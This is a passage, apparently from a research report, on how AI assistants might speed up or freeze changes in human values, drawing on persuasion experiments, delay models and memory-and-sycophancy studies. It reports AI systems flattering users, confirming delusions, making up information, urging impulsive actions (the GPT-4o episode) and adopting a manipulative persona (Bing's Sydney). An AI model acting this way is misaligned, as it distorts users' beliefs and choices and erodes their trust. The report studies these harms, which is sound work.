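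This is clearer evidence of preference change than most, because it concerns whom people would choose next time. People who take their problems to an AI instead of a friend may also lose a source of correction, depending on what the AI does. A friend who hears about the same problem every week can notice that someone's outlook is changing and say so.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Most models in the persuasion experiments had instructions to change minds, which chatbots normally don't. To see what happens in everyday use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work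 at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which included Claude confirming a delusion or making up information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Users handed over moral judgement to a severe degree even less often, in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In these conversations, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had been wrong, and often accepted Claude's answer.

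These rates are per conversation. If the severe distortions of belief were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one-in-three chance of experiencing at least one that year. But they probably cluster among people in distress, which lowers the risk for most users and raises it for a few.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Some users had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, or regretted sending messages it had written for them. The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had clearly become distorted. But they could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. They examined each conversation separately, so they would miss someone whose values moved slightly every week for a year.

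Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms more positively than usual, so training models on user ratings could make such conversations more common. Their share of rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons.

### Why one session cannot be multiplied

Part of the shift in opinion from each conversation fades before the next, so repeated conversations move opinion by less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. Ten conversations would add 100 points if nothing faded, but with fading the total just after each conversation would approach 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, and never exceed it.

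If the effects faded at the same rate but the conversations were weekly, the limit would be about 52 points. With daily conversations it would be more than 300, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. So the assumption that each conversation adds another 10 points must also fail eventually. People who already agree have less room to move, and they may have heard the arguments before.

Over years, the small part of the change that lasts matters more than the part that fades. In the 2026 follow-up, one conversation left a shift of 1.9 points. Ten conversations about the same issue would move a person 19 points if their lasting effects add up, but only 1.9 points if the later ones just restore what had faded since the first. Hackenburg and colleagues name whether the effects add up as a question for future research, and no experiment described here answers it.

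First-day results can overestimate or underestimate later effects. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people found a friendly AI less engaging after a month than their first conversation suggested, but became more attached to it. Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI about something personal made people more willing to do it again, so each such conversation may make another more likely.

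### Many users moved the same way

How far a population's average moves depends more on whether people move in the same direction than on how strongly AI affects each person. Suppose that conversations with AI move each of 1,000 people by 5 points, up or down at random with equal probability. The changes mostly cancel out, and the average typically moves by about 0.16 points. If the conversations instead move everyone by half a point in the same direction, the average moves by half a point, about three times as far, even though each person moves only a tenth as much.

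Ordinary influences on opinion are more like the first case, because friends, newspapers and preachers disagree. A few AI models serving hundreds of millions of people could be more like the second. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people toward personal focus, even though they come from three competing companies. The researchers suspect that the models reflect the outlook of the Western cultures that dominate their training. Such a shift can also be hard to see. The average moved, but the advice people wrote did not become more alike, and their rankings of values did not converge.

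Other kinds of influence partly cancel out. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment made some judgements stricter and others more lenient, which brings opinions closer together but has less effect on the average. Rival political campaigns that both use AI would also partly offset each other. A population's average is most at risk of shifting when every user's assistant leans slightly the same way and no comparable source leans the other way.

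The size of the effect also depends on how many people use the assistant and what they would have done without it. If 40% of adults use it and each keeps a shift of 1.9 points, the average for all adults moves by 0.76 points. But the persuasion experiments compared political conversations with neutral ones. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about immigration may ask a relative or watch a partisan news channel, which would also have moved them. The shift caused by the assistant could therefore be smaller than 1.9 points, or larger if the relative would have argued the other side.

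## What happens when change outruns correction

A shift of 0.76 points in a country's average opinion would hardly matter if it happened once. If it happened every year and nobody responded for five years, the country would have moved almost 4 points before anyone tried to stop it. A simple equation shows how the speed of a drift, the delay before people respond and the strength of their response combine. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real society:

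x′(t) = v − k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the *deviation*, which is how far the public's average view has moved, on a 100-point scale, from the view people would hold if they had already lived with the consequences. Its rate of change at time t is x′(t), in points a year. The drift v is how many points a year AI, or anything else, adds to the deviation. The last term is the correction. People respond at time t to the deviation τ years earlier, where τ is the correction delay and k is how strongly they respond. If k is 0.1, τ is 5 and the deviation was 20 points five years ago, people now push views back by 2 points a year.

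Suppose views drift by 1 point a year, about as fast as American support for same-sex marriage grew from 1996 to 2009, and the delay is five years. The five-year figure is a guess between the public's thermostatic reaction to budgets, which takes months, and the repeal of Prohibition, which took almost fifteen years.

For the first five years nobody pushes back, so the deviation grows to vτ = 5 points. The pushback then strengthens as people react to larger deviations. If it eventually balances the drift, x′ = 0 and k·x = v, so the deviation settles at v/k.

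A stronger response, meaning a larger k, makes v/k smaller, but people who react to five-year-old news keep pushing after the problem has shrunk. In *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, Haskovec (2020) sets out how the behavior of equations of this form depends on kτ, the strength of the response multiplied by the delay. When kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the deviation approaches its final level smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it overshoots that level and swings around it, but the swings die away. Above π/2, the swings keep growing.

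With a drift of 1 point a year and a delay of five years, three strengths of response give very different results:

| Strength k | kτ | What happens to the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.074 | 0.37 | Rises smoothly toward 13.6 points |
| 0.2 | 1 | Peaks at 7.5 points in year 10, falls to 3.8 around year 22, and settles at 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | Reaches 6.3 points in year 8, 2.7 points in the opposite direction in year 17, and 9.7 points in year 26, with ever larger swings after that |

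The strongest response that avoids overshoot has k = 1/(eτ). The deviation then settles at e·v·τ, or 2.72 × 1 × 5 = 13.6 points. A society that tolerates some overshoot can keep the deviation smaller. At k = 0.2 it never exceeds 7.5 points, but at k = 0.4 the backlash does more damage than the drift.

### Ten times the speed

If views drift by 10 points a year and the delay is still five years, the deviation reaches 50 points before anyone responds. The smallest deviation at which views could settle without overshoot is now 136 points. The scale has only 100 points, so views would reach the end of it before the correction could balance the drift. With k at 0.2, which allows overshoot, the deviation would still peak at 75 points.

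A stronger backlash can't make up for the extra speed unless people also notice the change sooner. To hold the deviation at 13.6 points, they would have to push back ten times as hard, with a k of 0.74. That makes kτ about 3.7, more than twice the level at which the swings start to grow. No value of k affects the 50 points that build up before the response begins. If the delay were also cut to six months, the deviation would be 5 points when the response started and could settle at 13.6 without overshoot, as in the slower case.

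Nobody has measured a lasting drift of 10 points a year from AI. The feed experiments found something closer to a one-time shift of a point or two, which would be no larger if society took a decade to correct it.

The equation also assumes that everyone takes equally long to respond, although brewers felt the harm of Prohibition at once and some of its supporters needed ten years. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, prove that varying the delays around the same average never makes a stable system unstable. But it can make overshoot begin at a lower kτ. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, with most people responding early and a few very late, the limit falls from 0.37 to 0.25, according to a result that Haskovec cites. With an average delay of five years, the smallest settled deviation without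 overshoot would then be 20 points instead of 13.6.

Speed matters much less if k is close to zero, as it was for most of the history of slavery. The deviation then grows for as long as the drift continues, even if it is slow.

### When people stop noticing

People are more likely to compare current views with what seems normal, which also moves, than with the fixed point assumed so far. Suppose that each year people's sense of normal closes a fraction λ of the gap between it and current views. The gap they feel grows at first, but stops growing once their sense of normal moves as fast as views do, at speed v. At that point λ times the gap equals v, so the gap settles at v/λ.

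The best measurement of such a process comes from *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019), which searched 2.18 billion American tweets from 2014 to 2016 for posts about the weather. It compared places where temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. Unusually cold weather prompted more posts than typical weather, except in places that had had such cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.2 a year.

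Moore and colleagues also used software to judge the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. After five to ten years of exposure, extreme temperatures still lowered people's mood as much as before, even though people had stopped remarking on the weather.

If λ is 0.2 and views drift 1 point a year, the change never feels larger than 5 points, even after thirty years, when views have moved 30 points. Suppose people object only when the felt gap exceeds 8 points. Any drift slower than 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points a year will then never lead people to object. A drift of 10 points a year crosses the threshold in about ten months, when views have moved just under 9 points.

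This can reverse the original claim, because the slow drift does more harm if it never provokes a response and the fast drift provokes a prompt response. The slow drift moves views by 30 points over thirty years. The fast drift moves them that far only if people take more than about two years to stop it after noticing it. If they take five years, it moves views by almost 59 points, and the fast drift is again more harmful.

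A fast change that stops also becomes normal eventually. If views jump by 20 points and stay there, the felt gap falls below 8 points after about four and a half years. If opponents need longer than that to organise, most people will no longer see anything to oppose.

AI might also make people's sense of what is normal adjust faster, since the system that changes their views may also supply much of what they compare them with. If λ were 2 a year instead of 0.2, a drift of 10 points a year would never feel like a change of more than 5 points. Fast change would then be as hard to notice as slow change, and views would shift much further before anyone objected.

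Nobody has measured λ for values, but people can quickly lose track of their own earlier beliefs. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks later, some of them read an article that argued against their view. On a 9-point scale where higher scores mean less extreme beliefs, their average moved from 2.2 to 4.0. When they were then asked to recall their original answers, the average was 3.6, so they recognised only 0.4 points of the 1.8-point change.

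A second experiment gave almost the same figures. Students who read an article they agreed with also recalled their answers as less extreme, by 0.4 points. This may be because Wolfe and Williams had chosen people with strong views, and strong answers tend to soften when a question is asked again. Still, the other students misremembered by three times as much. People who can't recall what they used to think are poor judges of whether a chatbot has changed their minds.

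New generations start with a different sense of normal. In ecology, where each generation takes the nature it grew up with as the standard, this is called *shifting baseline syndrome*. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* reviews surveys of how people of different ages see environmental decline. In one Alaskan case, the share who saw water quality and supply getting worse was over 70% lower among the young than among the old. Other cases found almost no difference, and some older people may have remembered the past as better than it was.

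Presenting the same trend differently can make a slow change easier to notice. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 people a graph of a fictional town's winters. Some saw average temperatures, and others saw whether the lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. A second experiment suggests that the lake data had more effect because it made the change look sudden. Both trends were gradual, but 73% of those who saw lake data thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures.

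A pollster could use the same effect by reporting the year in which a majority first preferred confiding in an AI, instead of a small yearly rise. This remedy is slightly dishonest, because it would attract attention partly by making a gradual change look sudden. The pollster would also need to have asked the question from the beginning.

### Who is left to object

People remember their own earlier views badly, so a society depends partly on those whose views have not changed to say what has. Much of the pushback also comes from them. The equation treats k as fixed, but k should fall as these people become fewer.

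Suppose that only people an AI system has not influenced push back, and that k is 0.074 when no one has been influenced. If the system reaches another 2% of adults each year, 90% are still unaffected when the response begins in year five, so the response is nearly at full strength. If it reaches another 15% each year, only 25% are unaffected by then, and k falls to a quarter of its original value. With the drift still at 1 point a year, the settled deviation rises from 13.6 points to 54. Rapid adoption can therefore do damage by leaving fewer people to object, even if the system moves the average no faster.

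This can happen without people abandoning their views, if they start making the same mistakes as one another. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains this with Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one assistant that is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time.

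Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that voters have never been fully independent, because they watch the same news, but see two differences with AI. First, assistants take part in work, private decisions and casual conversation all day, while the news takes up a limited part of it. Second, when a newspaper prints something false, its rivals can say so in public, but nobody else sees what an assistant told one user.

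Assistants may instead adapt to each user and confirm what that person already believes. This would preserve disagreement but make users harder to persuade, and correction depends on people who can change their minds as well as on those who dissented all along. Pauline Sabin, for example, was useful to the campaign against Prohibition because she had once supported the ban.

### Objecting through the same channels

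People who notice a problem still have to find each other, check the facts and get an institution to act, and they increasingly use AI for all of this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues review research which found that people using AI-powered search for political topics sought confirmation of their own views more than people using ordinary search did, even when the underlying sources were balanced.

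AI can also slow institutions down by letting people send them more than they can read. Public bodies have relied on the effort of writing a comment or filing an appeal to limit how many they receive. Even without AI, activists flooded election offices with records requests after the 2020 American election, and some offices, including the one in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections. AI lets people produce such requests with almost no effort. If an agency can read 1,000 comments a week and 3,000 arrive, the backlog grows by 2,000 a week. After ten weeks, a new comment has to wait twenty weeks for a reader, and the correction delay keeps growing.

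The agency could use AI to sort the comments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the software would determine whose comments get attention, and its errors could exclude some groups more than others. If a comment complains that AI systems have shifted public views, software with the same leanings as those systems might rank it as unimportant. This is speculation, but if it happened, it would be hard to detect from outside.

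A feed can affect a campaign more directly, because its ranking determines how many people see the campaign's posts. A movement against a platform's influence may depend on that platform to recruit members, whereas Prohibition's opponents did not need permission from the brewers or the temperance movement to reach the public.

### A correction that took five days

The companies that run these systems can also correct them much faster than a legislature could. OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made its GPT-4o model *sycophantic*, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

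| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | It finished the release |
| Sunday 27 | Staff concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the harm |
| Monday 28 | They began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) |

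The first effective response came about three days after the release began. With a delay that short, even a drift of 100 points a year would move people by less than 1 point before the correction started. Elections, courts and citizens' assemblies all respond far more slowly. A single company controlled the system, so it could stop the drift at its source, whereas in the equation people can only push against it.

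OpenAI had missed warnings before the release. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because a small group of users who tried it liked it. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A company that relies on its users' approval to judge whether all is well will be slow to notice problems with a change that users enjoy.

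The change was also large and sudden, and users had talked to the previous version only days before. If OpenAI had introduced the same flattery in fifty small steps over two years, each version might have seemed normal by the time the next one came out. The three-day correction of this abrupt failure is weak evidence of how long it would take to correct a gradual one.

OpenAI restored the model's earlier behaviour, but its accounts include no measurements of whether users' attitudes shifted during those days or shifted back afterwards. Any shift was probably small after so short a time. But restoring an old version might not reverse a shift that followed years of exposure, just as switching off X's algorithm did not move its long-term users' attitudes back.

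Central control lets a company correct a model quickly, but it also lets the company change what hundreds of millions of people hear within days. OpenAI took two days to release the flattering model to its users and about one to remove it.

AI may also help groups correct themselves. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator. British participants wrote down their opinions on a divisive issue, and a language model drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse. The participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were often closer to agreement afterwards. The successful statements took account of minority objections as well as the majority's view.

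A mediator like this could reduce the delay by shortening the time a group needs to work out what it wants to say. It would help less with noticing the problem or getting a government to act. The experiment did not test whether such discussions help people recognise that AI has changed their views. Participants' opinions changed during the process, as they are meant to in deliberation, but this makes the remedy another source of AI-induced preference change. The mediator would be safest to use if people could compare its results with those of groups that met without it.

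### Slow institutions and fast conversations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will change society quickly enough to cause this kind of trouble. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades, as those of earlier technologies did. Even if AI's abilities keep improving, they expect delays as companies turn models into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

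The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns against confusing a product's release with its spread. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. If people adopt AI slowly and use it lightly, v stays small and the usual corrections have time to work.

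This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms, where professional rules and legal liability limit what anyone can hand over to a machine, but weaker for values. A person doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adapt before asking a chatbot whether to leave a partner, and may act on the answer that evening. A regulator who wants to respond has to go through all the slow stages Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The speed limits they identify may therefore slow the correction more than the influence.

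They concede part of this. They write that the harm sycophantic chatbots did to some users surprised most observers, as did the popularity of AI companions. They also accept that earlier technologies rolled out gradually enough for people to learn about them before having to decide whether to use them, and that people no longer have that time. They propose that institutions become better at reacting to harms that nobody predicted, which in this report's terms means a shorter τ. They also point out that a widely predicted harm, AI manipulating elections, has not materialised.

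They are less convincing when they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The models that beat champion debaters in the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also persuaded people to give away more of a small bonus. That is a weak test of self-interest, but the result makes it less plausible that human persuaders are already near the limit.

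*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI's influence on culture might continue even if institutions adopt AI slowly. Affection, patience and understanding are scarce, and AI can supply them to anyone at any hour, so people have a reason to use it whether or not their employers do. As more of a society's conversation passes through AI, people who avoid it are at a greater disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance to weaken. Strikes and boycotts work because companies need workers and customers, and a company that can replace both has less reason to respond.

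In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney, an early example of a change that a company could not simply take back. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, can now slip into a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because the change existed only in its own software. Once a pattern has entered what people write and what other companies train on, no single operator can remove it. Sydney did little actual harm, though, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent similar personalities, so the problem has been partly corrected.

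*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human institutions decline. In the equation, this means holding v constant whatever happens to x. But building advanced AI takes factories, power stations, investors and stable governments. If AI damaged a society's institutions badly enough, the damage might also slow AI development and so reduce the drift. That would be a correction of a kind, but it would come only after the damage, and it would not counter shifts in values that left the economy running smoothly.

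Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence on how slowly organisations change, while Kulveit and colleagues describe how influence could bypass those organisations but don't measure how much of it does. No experiment described so far has measured v for regular users over several years. If regular users' views kept moving in the same direction by even 2 points a year relative to comparable non-users, they would shift by 10 points during a five-year delay before anyone responded. If their views levelled off after the first month, the same delay would matter very little.

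## How AI could slow or freeze value change

If regular users' views do level off, one reason might be that their assistants reinforce their existing views. An assistant with a memory tailors its help to what it has learned about a user, which may be out of date. Suppose it has learned over several years that a woman puts her career first. When promotions in her field become scarce, it may keep suggesting ways to win one, long after a friend would have asked whether she still wants it.

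### A person, an assistant and changing conditions

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's learned picture of those values, and E for the values that would serve the person best under current social conditions. V and M change at each step of the model:

V′ = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

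M′ = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person toward its picture of them with strength α, while the person's own experience pulls them toward E with strength w. The assistant also learns, closing a fraction λ of the gap between its picture and the person at each step. (λ is now the assistant's learning rate, and no longer the rate at which people's sense of normal adjusts.)

Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. Eventually the person and the assistant's picture move at that speed too, but some way behind. For the picture to move by v each step, λ times its gap from the person must equal v, so the gap is v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ each step. To keep up despite this, the person has to learn v + αv/λ from experience, which is w times their lag behind conditions. This gives

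lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

In the paper's standard settings, λ is 0.1, w is 0.05 and conditions move 0.002 a step. The equations then give these results for three strengths of pull:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Lag behind steadily moving conditions | Steps out of date | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change | Gap left 120 steps after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 | Under 1% |
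| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 80 | 37% |

A step has no fixed length in the model. If a step were a week, a person with no assistant would hold values suited to the conditions of about five months ago, and a person with the strongest assistant in the table would be more than two years behind.

In simulations of 1,000 people with assistants, Tomašev and colleagues also changed conditions suddenly. Populations with a weak pull recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 were still far from the new conditions when the run ended 120 steps later. The researchers describe these populations as trapped, but they also prove that the effect of any single shock eventually fades. The "lock-in" in this model is therefore slow recovery, which becomes permanent only if new shocks keep arriving before people have recovered from the last one.

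In the model, an assistant that learns faster reduces the average person's lag. At α = 0.5, raising the assistant's learning rate λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.06, because the assistant then pulls people toward values they held only a moment ago. Friends don't reduce the average lag, because they are just as far behind.

In two extensions of the model, the assistant slows change further. In one, people learn about the world partly through the assistant, which shows them conditions that resemble its picture of them. If half of what they learn comes this way, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In the other, institutions respond to what people currently want, so when people change slowly, the conditions they adapt to also change slowly. If institutions respond as strongly as people learn, this feedback cuts the speed at which conditions change to a half with no assistant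 and to a seventh with α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*. The lag at α = 0.5 shrinks from 0.24 to about 0.03, but only because conditions are changing more slowly.

### The trust trap

In the model, people keep using an assistant that holds them back because they decide how much to use it by how well it fits them, and the fit depends only on the gap v/λ. At the standard settings, the gap is 0.02 and people use the assistant more than 99% of the time, whether α is 0.1 or 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this the *trust trap*. Someone whose values have fallen far behind gets no warning from the assistant, because it has fallen behind with them.

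Sycophancy removes the warning that a poor fit would normally give. With a gap of 0.5, people in the model would use the assistant 29% of the time. If flattery hides four-fifths of the mismatch's effect, they use it 78% of the time.

However, the model doesn't yet test the trust trap. To keep it simple, the researchers made the assistant's pull (α) independent of how much people use it, so a person who gave up the assistant would still feel the same pull. The trap is a reasonable guess about what would happen if the assistant's influence depended on use.

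An experiment by Google DeepMind researchers casts doubt on the idea that people trust a chatbot because it fits them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had no information about the user. Over the five days, people felt closer to all three kinds and rated them as more competent, and personalization had no detectable effect on either trend. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized versions.

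If people come to trust any assistant they use daily, they have even less reason to leave one that has outdated information about them. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, so some of the rise in trust may have come from answering the same questions five times.

The evidence that memory makes assistants more agreeable is stronger. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students and gave several models a summary of each student. When the models judged personal dilemmas with these summaries, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change, so developers may be able to avoid the problem. In *PersistBench* (2026), removing stored memories made all five models tested this way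 substantially less sycophantic.

### How strong is the pull?

Nobody has measured α or λ for values, but some experiments give a rough idea. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked people to debate a chatbot that started from the opposite opinion. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by 0.87 points on average, or 0.93 if the chatbot had information about them. People who only read a fixed statement changed by 0.75. The chatbots' positions changed much more, by 1.19 and 1.48 points. An assistant that concedes so easily looks like one with a high λ and a low α, which would hardly slow anyone's value change. But the debates could last as little as ten minutes, and a chatbot conceding a point is different from one updating a profile it has built over years.

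Stored profiles narrow what people see. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 cases built from real users' conversations, asking open questions related to each user's known preferences. All ten of a model's answers amounted to the same suggestion in about 6% of cases without a memory and about 34% with one. Giving the model the full conversations did not have this effect on average, so the narrowing seems to come from how memory systems select and condense what they keep.

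*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that writers moved away from a model's first suggestions as they worked with it, and recovered much, but not all, of the variety those suggestions had removed.

### When falling behind is a good thing

The model counts the values that suit current conditions as best, so anyone whose values lag is worse off by definition. In a society that starts persecuting a minority, the people who adapt quickest would score highest. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish harmful from useful change, and that an anchor to older values might protect people from some catastrophes.

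The same equations show how much protection such an anchor could give. Suppose a moral panic shifts conditions by 1 for twenty steps and then passes. By the time it passes, people without assistants would have moved 63% of the way toward the new conditions, while people with α = 0.5 would have moved only 20%. Slow change gives a society more time to notice a mistake, and the anchor would restore some of that time.

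The proposed remedy has the same weakness. The assistant would relax its pull whenever the person's values are far from E. But an assistant can't observe E, so somebody would have to tell it which values are right for the times. During a panic, it would also relax its pull on exactly the people who were resisting.

### Locking in through a shared assistant

A single AI that learns from everyone could also freeze views by making people far too sure of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence and tells the AI what they think. The AI combines these opinions and reports the result to everyone. Each person then treats the result as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what they told the AI.

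Let N be the number of users, a the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and b the weight each user gives to the AI's. Each round of feedback between the users and the AI multiplies confidence by N × a × b. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the feedback fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and confidence in the first guesses grows exponentially. New evidence adds only a fixed amount each round, so it can never outweigh those guesses, and the group becomes certain of something false.

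This threshold looks alarmingly low for an AI with millions of users, but the paper notes that people and developers would probably give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The model also concerns questions with a true answer. Applied to values, it can show that people stop responding to new experience, but not that they have settled on the wrong values.

Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority". The simulated people were not told that the authority only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about humans, since every participant was a copy of the same model, was instructed how much to trust the authority, and received no new facts.

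The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. If the loop exists, each new version, trained on more recent human data, should narrow what people talk about. The researchers measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' own messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three version changes they could examine.

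Other results were less clear. The variety of these ideas fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed a loss of variety after new versions came out, but only two of these losses were statistically significant. They say they don't know why this happened. A new version might attract more messages about the tasks it does better, and people can ask about fewer subjects without holding fewer opinions.

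### Communities that choose to freeze

An online essay about AI and religious communities predicts that AI will both speed up cultural change and make it easier to escape, and that the faster change will drive people to escape it. In its scenario, which excludes AI takeovers, dictatorship and mass poverty, AI systems could try out provocative ideas much faster than human writers, and manipulating an ordinary person could become easy enough to be worthwhile. Parents who wanted to protect their children from the outside world would then have good reason to do so.

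Shutting out the outside world takes a lot of work today, and it leaves children with fewer qualifications and worse job prospects. With AI, a congregation could have thousands of gripping novels that share its beliefs, a tutor who teaches calculus well and never mentions evolution, and software that reads every message a child receives. If people no longer need to work, isolation does them little economic harm. If they also stop dying of old age, the elders who made the rules stay in charge. The essay imagines a Christian homeschooling group still teaching in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

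The disagreement is about what people want when they think carefully. Optimists expect communities like this to open up once their members have considered the evidence. The essay argues that most people care more about beliefs central to their identity than about believing whatever they would believe if better informed, and that they would switch to another AI if theirs told them their faith was mistaken.

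This is speculation, and it depends on companies selling such tools and governments allowing them. Children have left strict communities before, and some would presumably still find a way. Robin Hanson might welcome the result, because cultural selection requires many separate cultures. But selection also requires failing cultures to suffer for their mistakes, and communities that AI provides for would not.

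### A quick shift, then a standstill

The same people's values can also change quickly and then freeze. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version of their model in which developers give every assistant some fixed values. Suppose a person's values are at 0, which suits current conditions, and the developer's are at 1. If the developer's values influence the assistant's picture as strongly as the person does, and α is 0.1, the person's values move to 0.5 and stay there, covering nine-tenths of the distance in about 36 steps. If conditions later change by 1, the person's values will shift by only 0.5.

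A small experiment found a similar pattern in ideas rather than values. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied 61 students for a week and surveyed them again a month later. Using ChatGPT made the students more creative, but it also made their ideas more alike. Without ChatGPT, the creativity boost disappeared, but their ideas stayed more alike.

A fast change in values followed by a freeze is harder to correct than either one alone. If values change fast but don't freeze, people can still change back quickly once they notice the harm. If values freeze without a fast change first, the ones preserved are those people have had years to live with, and critics of the bad ones have had time to organise. When a fast change comes first, people hold values that nobody has tested, and the AI assistant then slows their return to the old ones.

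The table above shows how an assistant could slow a return to old values much more than it slows the original shift. A new assistant has no long record of its user, so it does little to resist a shift that happens while people are adopting it. At λ = 0.1, it learns nine-tenths of the new values in about 22 steps, and from then on it pulls people toward them. If the cause of the shift disappears and α is 0.5, people take 80 steps to get halfway back, compared with 14 without an assistant. Meanwhile, their sense of what is normal catches up with the new values, so fewer of them see anything to correct.

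Two things could prevent this. An assistant that has learned someone's values over ten years would resist a sudden shift, so the danger is greatest for new users, especially children, who have no earlier adult values for it to learn. Companies also keep replacing their models, as they did several times in the year WildChat covers. A new model could free people from the old position or move them all again.

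### What would reveal it

Researchers who begin a survey after the quick shift would find stable values and might conclude that AI had no effect. To detect the shift, they would need to survey people before they start using an assistant and at least yearly afterwards, along with similar people who don't use one. If AI does change values quickly and then keep them stable, the two groups' values should diverge soon after adoption and then remain different.

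Most adults' values barely change, so stable survey answers alone don't prove that values are frozen. A better sign is how people respond when conditions change. Inflation pushed every age group in Inglehart's surveys toward materialism for a while. If heavy users of AI assistants shifted noticeably less than other people during the next period of inflation, something would be keeping their values from changing. Variety of opinion is a poorer guide, because a country of isolated communities could have many different opinions even if none of them were changing.

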